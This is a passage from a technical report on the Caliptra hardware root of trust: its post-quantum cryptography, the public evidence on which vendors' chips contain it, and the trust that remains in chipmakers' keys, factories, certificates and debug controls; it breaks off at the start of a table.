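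According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest standard variants, and Caliptra uses the strongest. The algorithm's advantage appears as the polynomials get longer, but ML-DSA and ML-KEM keep them at 256 coefficients and gain strength by using more polynomials. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will matter for the standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

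CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. Caliptra follows only some of its advice on how to do so. Adams Bridge offers only the highest security level, in line with that advice. CIRG also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Caliptra does this by pairing Adams Bridge's schemes with P-384, but P-384 adds no defence against a quantum computer. LMS could provide a second such defence for firmware, while the chip's identity has only ML-DSA to protect it from a quantum attack.

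CIRG also wants operators to be able to replace a broken scheme quickly, which a fixed accelerator makes difficult. If someone broke ML-DSA, new firmware could run another algorithm in software, but the ROM would still check signatures the old way and the factory certificates would not change. The elliptic-curve engine has the same problem, because its algorithm is also built into hardware and ROM.

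On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography that affect some current systems but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't name any algorithm, so it doesn't show whether P-384 and the chips whose identity depends on it are affected.

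## Which chips contain Caliptra: promises and shipped products

Chipmakers have disclosed little about which of their chips contain Caliptra. The clearest confirmation for chips on sale comes from Axiado, which makes security chips for server motherboards. Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to putting Caliptra in their data-center chips, but no public confirmation has turned up for any particular model. NVIDIA helped found the project, but no such commitment from it has turned up.

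The table sorts the public evidence into three grades. A chip is confirmed if its maker has named it and said that it contains Caliptra. A general commitment covers a company's chips, or a class of them, without naming a model. Project membership means only that a company takes part in the work, and some members make no chips. The table also lists some well-known chips for which no confirmation has turned up. They may still contain Caliptra, because companies often leave a processor's security blocks out of their announcements.

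| Company | Chip | Caliptra version | Status | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiado | AX2000 and AX3000, security chips | 1.0, passive mode | Confirmed, on sale | Undated |
| Google | Its own cloud chips | Not stated | General commitment; Google describes Caliptra as in use | September 2024, July 2025 |
| Google | Ironwood, an AI accelerator | – | No confirmation | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Its own cloud chips | Not stated | General commitment | July 2025 |
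| Microsoft | Cobalt 200, a CPU | – | No confirmation | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200, an AI accelerator | – | No confirmation | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Azure Boost and Azure Integrated HSM | – | No confirmation | 2025 |
| AMD | Its server chips | Not stated | General commitment | July 2025 |
| AMD | EPYC Venice, a CPU | – | No confirmation | – |
| NVIDIA | None named | – | Project membership, as a founder | 2025 |
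| NVIDIA | Vera, Rubin and BlueField | – | No confirmation | – |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | None named | – | Project membership, through work on a storage feature of version 2.1 | October 2025 |
| ASPEED, Marvell, Nuvoton, ScaleFlux | None named | – | Project membership | Undated |
| Intel | None named | – | Member of the CHIPS Alliance, not a known participant in Caliptra | After October 2025 |

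### What the specification promises

In the version 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design themselves and for AMD's server chips. An intercept is the product generation in which a new block first appears. The companies have therefore committed to including Caliptra in some chip, but the passage doesn't name a chip model, a Caliptra version or a date.

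The passage doesn't mention NVIDIA, but the specification's contribution licence lists NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft. The licence doesn't list Google, although Google's chips are among those committed. A company can evidently help write the specification without promising to use it, and vice versa.

The commitments looked more definite in 2022. SemiAnalysis reported from that year's summit that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. In the article's subtitle, the newsletter promised Caliptra in "every chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD, and Nvidia", but it gave no target for NVIDIA.

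The 2024 target would have been hard to meet. The project finished version 1.0 only in early 2024, and a large processor commonly takes a year or more to go from finished design to volume production. A company that wanted Caliptra in working servers that year would have had to build in a pre-release version. In July 2025, the specification still described a commitment rather than a deployment, although that text may have been out of date.

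The same delay affects which version of Caliptra a chip can have. The verified circuits for version 2.0 were not due until February 2025, so any server processor in use at the end of 2026 that contains Caliptra probably has version 1.x, which lacks Adams Bridge. Most of the protection against quantum computers is likely to reach data centers later.

### Axiado's chips

Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU) is a chip that combines a four-core processor, a small neural-network processor for detecting attacks and a firewall for network traffic. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in this product family. The company says the AX2000, the AX3000 and two plug-in management cards for servers are available now.

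The founders' top priority was the CPU, followed by other chips that handle customers' unencrypted data. A TCU sits beside the CPU, so it wasn't their main target. Its Caliptra block can prove which firmware the TCU is running, but not which firmware the CPU is running, so the CPU still needs its own root of trust.

Axiado has also demonstrated the TCU with servers that use two generations of AMD's EPYC processors, Genoa and Turin. In one demonstration, a Genoa server answered the TCU's requests over SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to authenticate each other. The Caliptra block was in the TCU, so the demonstrations don't show that AMD's processors contain Caliptra. AMD launched Genoa in November 2022, when Caliptra had only reached version 0.5.

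Customers can configure a TCU to bypass Caliptra, in which case Axiado's own security subsystem takes the measurements. The model number alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an attestation comes from Caliptra.

After the release of version 2.1, the analyst firm ABI Research wrote that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line with Caliptra. ABI overlooked Axiado's undated announcement, unless that came later, but its statement is consistent with what the larger companies have published. ABI expected adoption to speed up in 2026.

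### Google describes Caliptra as in use

Google has made the strongest general commitment. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes the security hardware in the company's data centers as of September 2024 and includes Caliptra among the main components. It describes Caliptra in the present tense as a root of trust for chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators).

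Google's offload processors, which encrypt data on its way to storage or the network, have either Caliptra or Titan for protection. Titan is Google's separate security chip, which sits between a server's firmware storage and the chips that boot from it. Google doesn't specify which offload processors have Caliptra and which have Titan.

Taken literally, this means some Google hardware contained Caliptra by September 2024, which would fit the target reported in 2022. However, companies often describe an architecture before they have finished installing it. The passages on Caliptra also name types of chip rather than models, so customers who rent a machine with Google's Axion CPU can't conclude from them that the CPU contains Caliptra.

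Ironwood, a recent TPU, is a good candidate for containing Caliptra. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. The chip also supports two standard extensions of PCIe, the link between a processor and its accelerators. These extensions let the host request proof of the accelerator's identity and a report of its measurements. Caliptra is designed to supply the keys and measurements for such a report, and Google had already named TPUs as a place to use Caliptra.

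But the slides never identify the root of trust as Caliptra. Ironwood must also contain other security circuits, because Caliptra 1.x can't enforce secure boot for the rest of a chip. Version 2.0 can, but Google was already deploying Ironwood in large numbers in August 2025, only six months after the planned date for the verified 2.0 circuits. If Ironwood contains Caliptra, the block is almost certainly in passive mode, next to Google's own boot controller.

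OpenTitan, another Google project, is also an open-source root of trust and is easy to confuse with Caliptra. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip, made by the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton, were on sale. Engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, but OpenTitan is a separate chip with its own design, so the Chromebooks aren't evidence that Caliptra is in production. The announcement does show that Google is willing to name a product and its manufacturer when it wants to publicise an open root of trust.

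### Microsoft's own chips

Microsoft promotes Caliptra more than any other founder does. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) presented it as one of five parts of Azure's security design, along with Azure Boost, the Azure Integrated HSM, a server management module, and confidential computing. Two months later, Bryankel wrote that there had been "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0, but named no chip that contains it.

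Cobalt, Microsoft's own CPU for general cloud computing, would be an obvious place for Caliptra. The first model, Cobalt 100, became generally available in October 2024, probably too early to include the finished Caliptra 1.0. Its successor, Cobalt 200, is a better candidate. *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) reported that the first production servers were running in Microsoft's data centers in November 2025. It describes memory encryption that is on by default, circuits for cryptography, and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which isolates a customer's virtual machine from the operator's software. Customers need attestation to rely on that isolation, so the chip must have some root of trust, but the announcement doesn't identify it.

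Microsoft's AI accelerator, Maia 200, shows how little can be concluded from such an omission. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes the chip in great detail, down to the engines that move data between its smallest memories. It doesn't mention Caliptra or any other root of trust, but it is hard to believe that Microsoft would build a data-center chip without one.

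The Azure Integrated HSM probably does not contain Caliptra. A hardware security module (HSM) stores cryptographic keys and uses them for other programs without revealing the keys. Kelly's slides describe Microsoft's version as a chip deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, the code is based on Cerberus, Microsoft's older root of trust, and a dedicated processor in the chip runs the root-of-trust firmware. That firmware is written in C, while Caliptra's is written in Rust.

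A chip that contains Caliptra has to deliver a firmware bundle to it at every cold boot. Microsoft's list of the parts in the HSM's complete firmware image doesn't include a Caliptra bundle. This is better evidence of Caliptra's absence than the lack of a mention in the Cobalt announcement, because a list of firmware parts should include Caliptra's if the chip uses it. However, the chip could get a bundle from elsewhere, or a later generation could add Caliptra.

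It is less clear whether the other two components contain Caliptra, because Microsoft doesn't state that either does and discusses Caliptra separately as an open-source project. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes Azure Boost as the server's security controller, which runs the cloud's management software separately from customers' programs. The management module contains Hydra, a baseboard management controller with a built-in root of trust. Microsoft designed Hydra with Nuvoton and announced it together with Caliptra in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, so at least the original Hydra dates from before Caliptra was finished.

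### AMD's server chips

AMD is the only company with a recorded commitment to put Caliptra in processors that it sells. This matters more than a similar promise from Google or Microsoft, whose own chips mostly stay in their own data centers. AMD's server processors are also used in other clouds and in company data centers, so customers there could get a common root of trust without their provider designing any chips.

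The commitment covers AMD's "server silicon products". These must include at least some EPYC processors, since CHIPS Alliance uses the commitment to argue that the project has reached one of the two main suppliers of server CPUs. It is less clear whether they also include Instinct, AMD's AI accelerators, or Pensando, its network processors.

Turin came out in October 2024, so its design was probably complete before Caliptra 1.0 was released. Venice, the next EPYC generation, is the first that seems late enough to include Caliptra, but AMD does not appear to have said that it does.

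AMD's work on OpenPRoT is another sign that it takes Caliptra seriously. ABI Research describes AMD as the driving force behind OpenPRoT, a set of firmware for the root of trust on a server's motherboard, which can work on top of Caliptra. But AMD also has its own technologies for secure boot and for encrypting customers' memory, and ABI thinks it wants to keep both options open. Passive mode would allow this, with few changes to boot code that already works.

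### NVIDIA's own root of trust

NVIDIA's position is the hardest to explain. It has one of the four votes on Caliptra's technical committee, according to the project's 2025 slide deck. When the project started, Paul Chou, NVIDIA's director of platform architecture and security, said the company was working with Caliptra on secure and standardised protocols for confidential devices. The quotation, in the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, contains no promise to build Caliptra into a product.

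NVIDIA's GPUs already have a root of trust. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the one in Hopper and Blackwell, two recent GPU generations. The FSP starts from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power. Once the FSP is ready, the operating system's driver sends it the location of the next firmware, with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP starts the firmware only if these are valid. That firmware then authenticates and loads the program that manages the GPU.

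The FSP therefore controls the boot, as Caliptra does in subsystem mode but not in passive mode. It also simplified NVIDIA's design, because earlier GPUs divided this work among several processors and firmware stages. Hopper and Blackwell are very unlikely to contain Caliptra in addition to the FSP, because NVIDIA introduced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, the same month as Caliptra's version 1.0 specification.

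NVIDIA also has a shared set of parts for building such processors. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) describes small control processors that use the same open instruction set as Caliptra's. A typical NVIDIA chip has 10 to 40 of them, for tasks including power management, video and security. The kernel documentation doesn't identify the type of core in the FSP. The control processors belong to a common subsystem called Peregrine, which has its own security circuits and serves more than 30 applications. A small program called a separation kernel isolates pieces of software on the same processor from each other, so that NVIDIA can verify each one independently. The company also has a team that attacks its designs to find weaknesses.

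NVIDIA has been slower to commit, perhaps because it already reuses Peregrine across its products. That leaves it with less to gain from a shared design, and adding a second root of trust or replacing the first would take extra work.

Customers would benefit from Caliptra's openness. NVIDIA provides high-level overviews of confidential computing on its GPUs but leaves many technical details of the FSP and related processors unspecified (Gu, 2026). Caliptra wouldn't replace all the private code on these processors, but outsiders could inspect the part that holds the identity keys and signs the measurements.

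Quantum computers could also give NVIDIA a reason to switch to Caliptra. In Hopper and Blackwell, the FSP checks an RSA signature, which Shor's algorithm would break. Caliptra 2.x would provide a ready-made replacement, though NVIDIA could instead add a new signature algorithm to the FSP.

ABI's analysts believe that NVIDIA, like AMD, wants to have both its own root of trust and Caliptra available. No known NVIDIA statement describes how the two would work together or places Caliptra in the company's Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs or BlueField network processors.

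### Intel and the smaller suppliers

Intel wasn't one of Caliptra's founders in 2022, although it was working with Microsoft and Google on Project Kirkland. ABI now lists Intel as a member of the CHIPS Alliance, but the alliance hosts many open hardware projects, so membership doesn't mean that Intel contributes to Caliptra or uses it. Intel has several boot-protection technologies of its own, as well as TDX, which isolates customers' virtual machines. Its absence leaves a large gap in Caliptra's adoption, since Intel is evidently the other of the "two key CPU vendors" CHIPS Alliance refers to.

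The project's website lists eight more companies as part of the Caliptra community: AMI, Antmicro, ASPEED, Axiado, Lubis EDA, Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux. AMI writes firmware, Antmicro is an engineering company and Lubis EDA checks chip designs for errors, so these three may well be helping with other companies' chips.

The rest sell chips in which Caliptra would make sense. ASPEED and Nuvoton make baseboard management controllers, which have access to much of a server and are valuable targets for attackers. Marvell makes chips for networking, storage and cryptographic keys, and ScaleFlux makes controllers for solid-state drives. ABI calls Marvell and Nuvoton "implied adopters", which seems to mean it infers adoption from their participation.

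All of these companies are at least members of the project. Any of them may also describe Caliptra in the data sheet of a particular chip, where few people would notice it.

### Storage drives and OCP LOCK

Storage makers have a special reason to be interested in Caliptra, because version 2.1 includes OCP LOCK for self-encrypting drives. These drives encrypt everything they store with media encryption keys, so deleting every copy of the keys in effect erases the drive. But the operator has to trust the drive's private firmware to delete every copy, and many data centers physically destroy old drives instead.

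With OCP LOCK, a Caliptra block in the drive's controller takes over this job. It generates and protects the keys, which the hardware keeps isolated. After an erasure, it can provide a signed report that the keys are gone. ICMC's *Adams Bridge ML-KEM Integration for Post-Quantum OCP LOCK in Caliptra* (2026) lists less electronic waste among the benefits.

Microsoft and Google developed OCP LOCK with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, three makers of solid-state drives. The drive makers showed more interest than membership alone would, because they helped define a feature that is useful only in their type of product, but they did not commit to selling drives with Caliptra. The circuits for version 2.1 became available in October 2025, so a drive with a controller designed around them would probably not have been ready by the end of 2026.

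### Would Google and Microsoft require it?

After talking to engineers at the 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require Caliptra in all computing and networking chips for their data centers, as well as in memory and storage controllers. The newsletter gave no starting date, saying only that future designs would "eventually" have to comply. No published purchasing rule from either company has turned up, so this remains a second-hand account of their plans.

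Both companies would have a good reason for such a rule. In the Hot Chips slides, the project complained about the work that different roots of trust cause for cloud operators. If nine out of ten suppliers switch to Caliptra, an operator still has to maintain separate tools and procedures for the tenth. Much of the saving comes only when nearly all suppliers have switched, so a cloud provider gains more from a general requirement than from persuading suppliers one at a time.

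However, the companies' purchases suggest that they haven't applied a strict rule to existing products. Kelly's August 2025 slides list Azure's confidential computing services, which include virtual machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU. Caliptra was unfinished when NVIDIA introduced the H100, and Intel has no known part in the project. The list would be consistent with a rule that applied only to new designs, since chips take years to develop and servers stay in use for years afterwards.

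Google has another way to deal with hardware that doesn't meet its standards. In its X4 machines, which are servers designed by another company, Google routes the design-specific management traffic through its own offload processors, so its infrastructure doesn't have to rely on that company for authentication or network security. This protects Google from weaknesses in the server, but it doesn't give tenants an attestation from inside the processor.

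A requirement also works only if the buyer can realistically refuse the product. Cloud providers can choose among several makers of drives, network chips and management controllers, and AMD competes with Intel for their CPU orders. They have much less power over NVIDIA, because AI customers often ask for its GPUs specifically and have competed for a limited supply. ABI writes that cloud providers "dictate the direction" and that suppliers of security designs will have to follow. This is plausible for a company that licenses security blocks to chipmakers, but not for NVIDIA.

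The known commitments roughly fit this explanation. The two buyers have promised to use Caliptra in their own chips, and AMD, which needs their orders, has made a similar promise. Most of the chipmakers on the project's list sell parts that a cloud provider could buy elsewhere. NVIDIA, which has the strongest bargaining position, hasn't made a public commitment.

However, the cost of developing a root of trust would produce much the same pattern. Caliptra is free, so it is most attractive to smaller companies that would otherwise have to buy or develop a design. NVIDIA already has its own root of trust and would save little. The public evidence can't show which explanation is correct, and both may be true. Intel doesn't fit the purchasing explanation well, since it also sells CPUs to Google and Microsoft but has made no known commitment to Caliptra.

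The two buyers' influence is also limited because Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, isn't a founder of Caliptra and relies on Nitro, its own system of security hardware. A chipmaker that sells to all three companies can't assume that Caliptra alone will satisfy them.

ABI sees the open design as a way for cloud providers to gain influence over the lowest level of their servers without a conflict with their suppliers. If Microsoft had developed a private block and told AMD to install it, AMD would have had good reason to object to putting a customer's secret design into its own product. A shared design lets AMD inspect everything and vote on changes, and it gives the two buyers more consistent hardware.

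Large buyers such as Google or Microsoft can also get information that isn't public. Before ordering, they can ask a supplier which version of Caliptra a chip contains and how the supplier has connected it, and can make the answer a condition of the contract. A tenant who rents one virtual machine lacks this leverage and has to rely on public documents and the chip's certificates.

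## What the chipmaker supplies and controls

Even when a chip definitely contains Caliptra, much of what Caliptra depends on is private. The chipmaker supplies the keys, random noise, memories, clock and several status signals that the published block needs from the rest of the chip. The chipmaker also runs or hires the factory, issues the chip's certificate and signs its firmware. A company building the version 2.x subsystem into a new server CPU could make a mistake or cheat at each step.

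### From source code to circuits

Chipmakers start with the published RTL, which they are supposed to adopt unmodified. They can't manufacture it without some changes, though, because every factory has its own library of basic cells. CHIPS Alliance's integration specification for the Caliptra core lists seven files in which chipmakers should change settings or substitute their own parts, such as the gates that switch a clock on and off.

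A synthesis tool then turns the RTL into logic gates and removes anything that looks redundant. But some of Caliptra's logic is redundant on purpose. If a circuit makes a security decision twice, an attacker who disturbs one copy with an electrical pulse may leave the other intact. Caliptra's designers put a tag in the names of the cells that must survive synthesis. The chipmaker has to configure its tools to leave those cells alone, and then check that the gates still match the RTL. If it gets this wrong, the chip will probably pass all its ordinary tests, since the missing logic matters only during an attack.

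A dishonest chipmaker could edit the RTL. That would break the trademark rules, but the finished chip would look the same from outside. The ROM would be even easier to change. The published block has connections for Caliptra's memories, including the ROM, but not the memories themselves, so the chipmaker puts the ROM's contents into the silicon. Caliptra's certificates contain hashes of the FMC and the runtime firmware but not of the ROM. Adding a ROM hash wouldn't help much, because an altered ROM could report a false one.

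Likewise, the rest of the chip can't directly read Caliptra's instruction and data memories as long as the chipmaker hasn't given them a second connection. Chipmakers can have legitimate reasons to add circuits around these memories. In one example from CHIPS Alliance, the chipmaker's own error-correction logic can also inject errors for testing, a function that production chips have to disable.

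### Two keys in the wiring

The chipmaker also supplies two secret keys. The 256-bit obfuscation key decrypts the UDS seed and the field entropy. The 512-bit key authenticates the chip's request for a certificate. The chipmaker usually adds both keys to the nearly finished design, which should limit the number of engineers who see them. CHIPS Alliance advises using a new 512-bit key for each project but lets each company decide whether to change the obfuscation key between revisions of the same chip.

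Every chip made from the design normally contains the same two keys. In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, eMemory warns of a "global break", in which an attacker takes one chip apart and makes the obfuscation useless for the whole product line. eMemory sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but CHIPS Alliance also has a low opinion of shared keys.

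CHIPS Alliance allows chipmakers to use a physical unclonable function (PUF) for the obfuscation key instead. A PUF is a circuit that derives a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so each chip gets its own key. This limits the damage from an attack on one chip. Using a PUF still requires trusting the chipmaker, which designs or buys the circuit and could record its output at the factory.

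The keys could also leak through scan chains. To test a chip, a factory links its storage cells into these chains and shifts their contents out one bit at a time. If the cells that hold a key are in a chain, the key comes out too, so the chipmaker has to keep those cells out of the chains.

### Random noise

Caliptra makes its random numbers from raw electrical noise, and the chipmaker supplies the noise source. The ROM runs two main checks on the noise. The first counts the 1s in each 2,048-bit window, with default limits of 512 and 1,536. The second looks for long runs of the same value. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends measuring the noise on the finished silicon and basing the limits on those measurements rather than using the defaults.

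These checks catch a broken source but not necessarily a predictable one. A source that alternated between 0 and 1 would pass both. A dishonest chipmaker could also replace the noise with the output of a cipher whose key it had kept. That output would pass any practical statistical test, and the chipmaker could recompute every number.

The checks are lenient because they were meant for a modest purpose. According to the core's integration specification, the ROM uses random numbers only to defend against electrical attacks, not for cryptography. But in subsystem mode, the ROM can also take the UDS seed from this generator. The chip's most important secret then appears to depend on a source that has passed only the lenient checks, unless the factory tests the noise more strictly first.

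A chip in passive mode can omit this generator and send Caliptra finished random numbers instead. If the chipmaker doesn't lock the register that receives them, Caliptra accepts numbers from any component on the bus. CHIPS Alliance discourages omitting the generator in production chips and doesn't allow it in the subsystem.

### Clock and reset

An attacker who controls a processor's clock can make the processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that rejects a bad signature, by sending it a clock pulse that is too short. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the core's clock to come from an oscillator on the chip. But its integration specification for the subsystem also permits "a stable external oscillator", so a chipmaker that read only that document could choose the weaker arrangement in good faith.

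If an attacker could reset Caliptra by cutting its power while the rest of the chip kept running, Caliptra would restart with empty measurement registers. Malicious firmware already running on the chip could then send it the measurements of a clean boot, and Caliptra would sign them. To prevent this, the chipmaker must tie Caliptra's power signal to that of the whole chip and may not switch Caliptra off separately. It must also limit the code and settings that survive such a reset, and explain why any of them need to.

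In the subsystem, the core's reset signal and the go bit for the MCU's firmware both leave the published block and return through the chipmaker's wiring. Normally the chipmaker connects each output straight back to its input. A dishonest chipmaker could instead drive the go input directly, and the MCU would then treat whatever was in its memory as approved. This would bypass Caliptra's check of the MCU's firmware, which is the strongest control in version 2.x.

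### Status signals and bus identities

Caliptra receives its security state on three wires. One indicates whether debugging is locked, and the other two give the life-cycle state. A separate signal indicates that the factory is about to use the scan chain. The chipmaker has to hold this signal on for 5,000 clock cycles (12.5 microseconds at 400 MHz) before scanning starts, so that Caliptra can clear its secrets. If scanning starts too early, some of those secrets could still be shifted out.

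Caliptra also relies on the 32-bit tag that identifies the sender of each bus request. The mailbox accepts one default tag and up to five others, and a separate setting restricts which senders may write to Caliptra's fuse registers. The chipmaker assigns the tags, and its bus has to deliver them unchanged. If the boot controller and a network controller had the same tag, an attacker who took over the network controller could send commands to Caliptra as the boot controller. CHIPS Alliance recommends fixing the permitted tags in hardware, or having the chipmaker's ROM set them before any mutable firmware runs.

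A sender with a permitted tag can also lock the mailbox and never release it. Caliptra's firmware can break the lock, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require it to. If the mailbox stays locked, the server can't attest, which is inconvenient but doesn't deceive anyone.

The subsystem's fuse controller is stricter. It has a table of which senders may write which fuses, and it checks that the data, address and write command all come from the same sender. If they don't, it abandons the operation and accepts no further attempts until the next cold reset.

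### The UDS seed at the factory

To create the UDS seed inside the chip, the factory sets a request bit through JTAG, the chip's test port. Caliptra's ROM confirms that the chip is in its manufacturing state and then sends a random seed to the fuse controller. The factory then burns the seed into the fuses.

This keeps the seed away from the factory's computers but doesn't hide it from the chipmaker. The ROM sends the seed over the chipmaker's bus to an address that the chipmaker has fixed in the design, and a dishonest chipmaker could build the bus to keep a copy. Unless a PUF generates the obfuscation key, the chipmaker also knows that key and could use it with the copied seed to compute the UDS.

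If the seed comes from outside the chip, someone could copy it from any machine that handles it. CHIPS Alliance tells chipmakers to consider whether the equipment could put the same seed into several chips. Those chips would have the same permanent identity, so a key stolen from one would work for all of them. CHIPS Alliance also asks whether anyone involved could use the obfuscation key to reveal the UDS.

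The factory also sets the other fuses, including the hash of the chipmaker's public keys and the life-cycle state. Leaving a chip marked as unprovisioned can be a serious mistake, because Caliptra's ROM then doesn't reject firmware whose signing keys don't match the fuses. The mistake is visible from outside the chip because the FMC alias certificate carries a flag for it.

### How an impostor could get a certificate

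Once the UDS seed is in place, the chip needs a certificate for its IDevID key. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The factory puts the chip in its manufacturing state and asks Caliptra for a certificate signing request.
2. Caliptra's ROM derives the IDevID key pair and puts the request in the mailbox memory. The request contains the public key, and the private key stays inside Caliptra.
3. A test machine reads the request and sends it to the chipmaker's certificate authority.
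4. The authority signs a certificate, using a key that it keeps in a hardware security module.
5. The chipmaker stores the certificate, or the parts needed to rebuild it, where the chip can find them later.

The third step is the weak point in version 1.0. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that someone between the chip and the certificate authority could generate a key pair on a laptop, put the public key in a correctly formatted request and submit it among the real ones. Caliptra 1.0 adds nothing to a genuine request that the authority could use to distinguish it from a false one. If the authority signed the false request, the attacker would have a permanent identity that chained back to the chipmaker, without extracting a secret from any chip.

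Chipmakers can defend against this with their own measures, such as an isolated factory network, and CHIPS Alliance expects them to analyse the risk for each chip. A company that sells processors for confidential computing also has good commercial reasons to take such measures. But the measures are private, and a version 1.x certificate doesn't show what they were.

In version 2.0, Caliptra can use the 512-bit key to compute an authentication code for the request. A certificate authority that has the same key can reject a request without a valid code. Caliptra loads the key only in the manufacturing state, so an attacker shouldn't be able to get more codes from a finished production chip.

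This makes the attack much harder but not impossible. Every chip of the design has the same key, so an attacker could extract it from one chip and use it against a factory still making others. The authentication code also can't be used to detect whether someone has copied the UDS seed or put it in two chips, because a real Caliptra with a stolen seed still produces a valid request.

Caliptra offers no protection from the chipmaker, which runs the certificate authority and can sign a certificate for any key, including one that doesn't belong to any chip. An intruder who gains control of the authority can do the same. CHIPS Alliance strongly advises policies to prevent false IDevID certificates, but the chipmaker enforces those policies on itself.

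### After the chip leaves the factory

The chipmaker keeps considerable control over chips it has sold, through the MCU's ROM and firmware and through its signing keys for Caliptra's firmware. Besides its four elliptic-curve keys, it can have up to 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys under version 2.0. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the LMS keys on several hardware security modules in different places, so that a single theft or fire shouldn't affect all of them, but nobody outside the company can see whether it has done so.

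A chipmaker that misuses its signing keys leaves evidence, because the certificates contain the hash of Caliptra's firmware. The firmware bundle has a field for the exact version of the source code behind each program. If the build is reproducible, an outsider can compile that version and compare the result. MCU firmware also has a hash, but it is less useful if the chipmaker keeps the source private.

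Chipmakers sometimes need to debug a chip that has already been in a customer's server. In the Caliptra subsystem, someone first has to set a physical pin called debug intent, so a purely remote attacker shouldn't be able to start the unlock. The chip also stores hashes of the public keys that can authorise an unlock. Caliptra's ROM supports eight debug levels.

Caliptra clears its secrets in a debug state, so a stolen debug key shouldn't be enough to forge an attestation. CHIPS Alliance forbids chipmakers to allow powerful features, such as reading customers' memory, at any debug level that leaves those secrets in place, but customers can't see which features the chipmaker allows at each level.

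The life-cycle controller will move a chip to its repair state or scrap it permanently only if another physical pin is on. The controller also checks secret tokens for some changes of state. The fuses contain only hashes of these tokens, so reading the fuses isn't enough to unlock a chip, but the chipmaker has to keep the tokens safe for as long as it services the product.

### A debug flaw in AMD's processors

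The debug circuits in the rest of a chip can also have flaws. AMD (2026) disclosed CVE-2025-52533, a flaw in the access control of an on-chip debug interface in its EPYC server processors. An attacker who already had high privileges on the server could switch the interface on and possibly read or alter data. AMD rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. It affects the Naples, Rome and Milan generations, which all came out before the Caliptra project began.

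AMD gave server makers a firmware fix for Milan in January 2025, more than a year before the bulletin. It plans no fix for Naples and Rome because they lack SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating a customer's virtual machine from the operator. An attacker needs full control of the operating system and administrator access to the BMC to use the flaw. AMD argues that the debug interface on the older chips gives such an attacker nothing extra.

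That argument is reasonable for those two generations, but the flaw was serious on Milan because Milan has SEV-SNP, which is supposed to protect customers even from an administrator with that much access.

Caliptra would help against a flaw like this only if opening the interface also changed Caliptra's debug signal, and AMD doesn't describe the wiring. If the signal stayed the same, customers would keep receiving valid attestations while the attacker read their data, even with the open design working correctly.

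Caliptra would be more useful once a fix was available. New firmware has a new measurement, so customers could refuse to send data to servers that hadn't installed the fix.

### What the specification leaves out

Besides foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog circuits and post-manufacture testing, the version 2.0 specification excludes certification and the factory's security procedures.

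Some of these exclusions are unavoidable. A public project can't write a layout for every factory's process, and factories generally keep the details confidential. The noise source is partly analog because it has to pick up physical randomness. But these parts also determine whether the assumptions in the RTL hold. As eMemory writes, Caliptra "presupposes that the underlying hardware can deliver ideal physical primitives".

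CHIPS Alliance argues that a root of trust doesn't need its own certificate. Certification matters when a larger product needs it, for example when a cloud provider wants government approval for an encrypted link that relies on Caliptra's identity. That leaves certification to the companies that build or use the larger product.

The threat model also excludes invasive attacks, in which someone opens the chip's package or strips away its layers. It includes attacks from outside the package, such as electrical pulses and power measurements, and CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against them. Although invasive attacks are out of scope, CHIPS Alliance still requires fuses that an attacker can't read without destroying the chip. eMemory claims that ordinary fuses are clearly legible under an electron microscope once someone has removed the layers above them.

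CHIPS Alliance accepts the risk that an attacker could read a chip's unique device secret (UDS) by destroying the chip, because the attacker is left with a dead chip. To use the UDS against the chip's owner, they would typically have to get a counterfeit into the supply chain, which is difficult. This is less reassuring for a cloud provider's customers, because an attacker could buy a processor, destroy it to get the UDS and then imitate it, and the customers couldn't tell that the chip no longer existed.

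### Who sets each input

An outsider here means someone with the published source and the chip's attestation, but no access to the chipmaker's private files.

| Input | Who sets it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's circuits as built | Chipmaker and factory, from the public RTL | No, short of taking chips apart |
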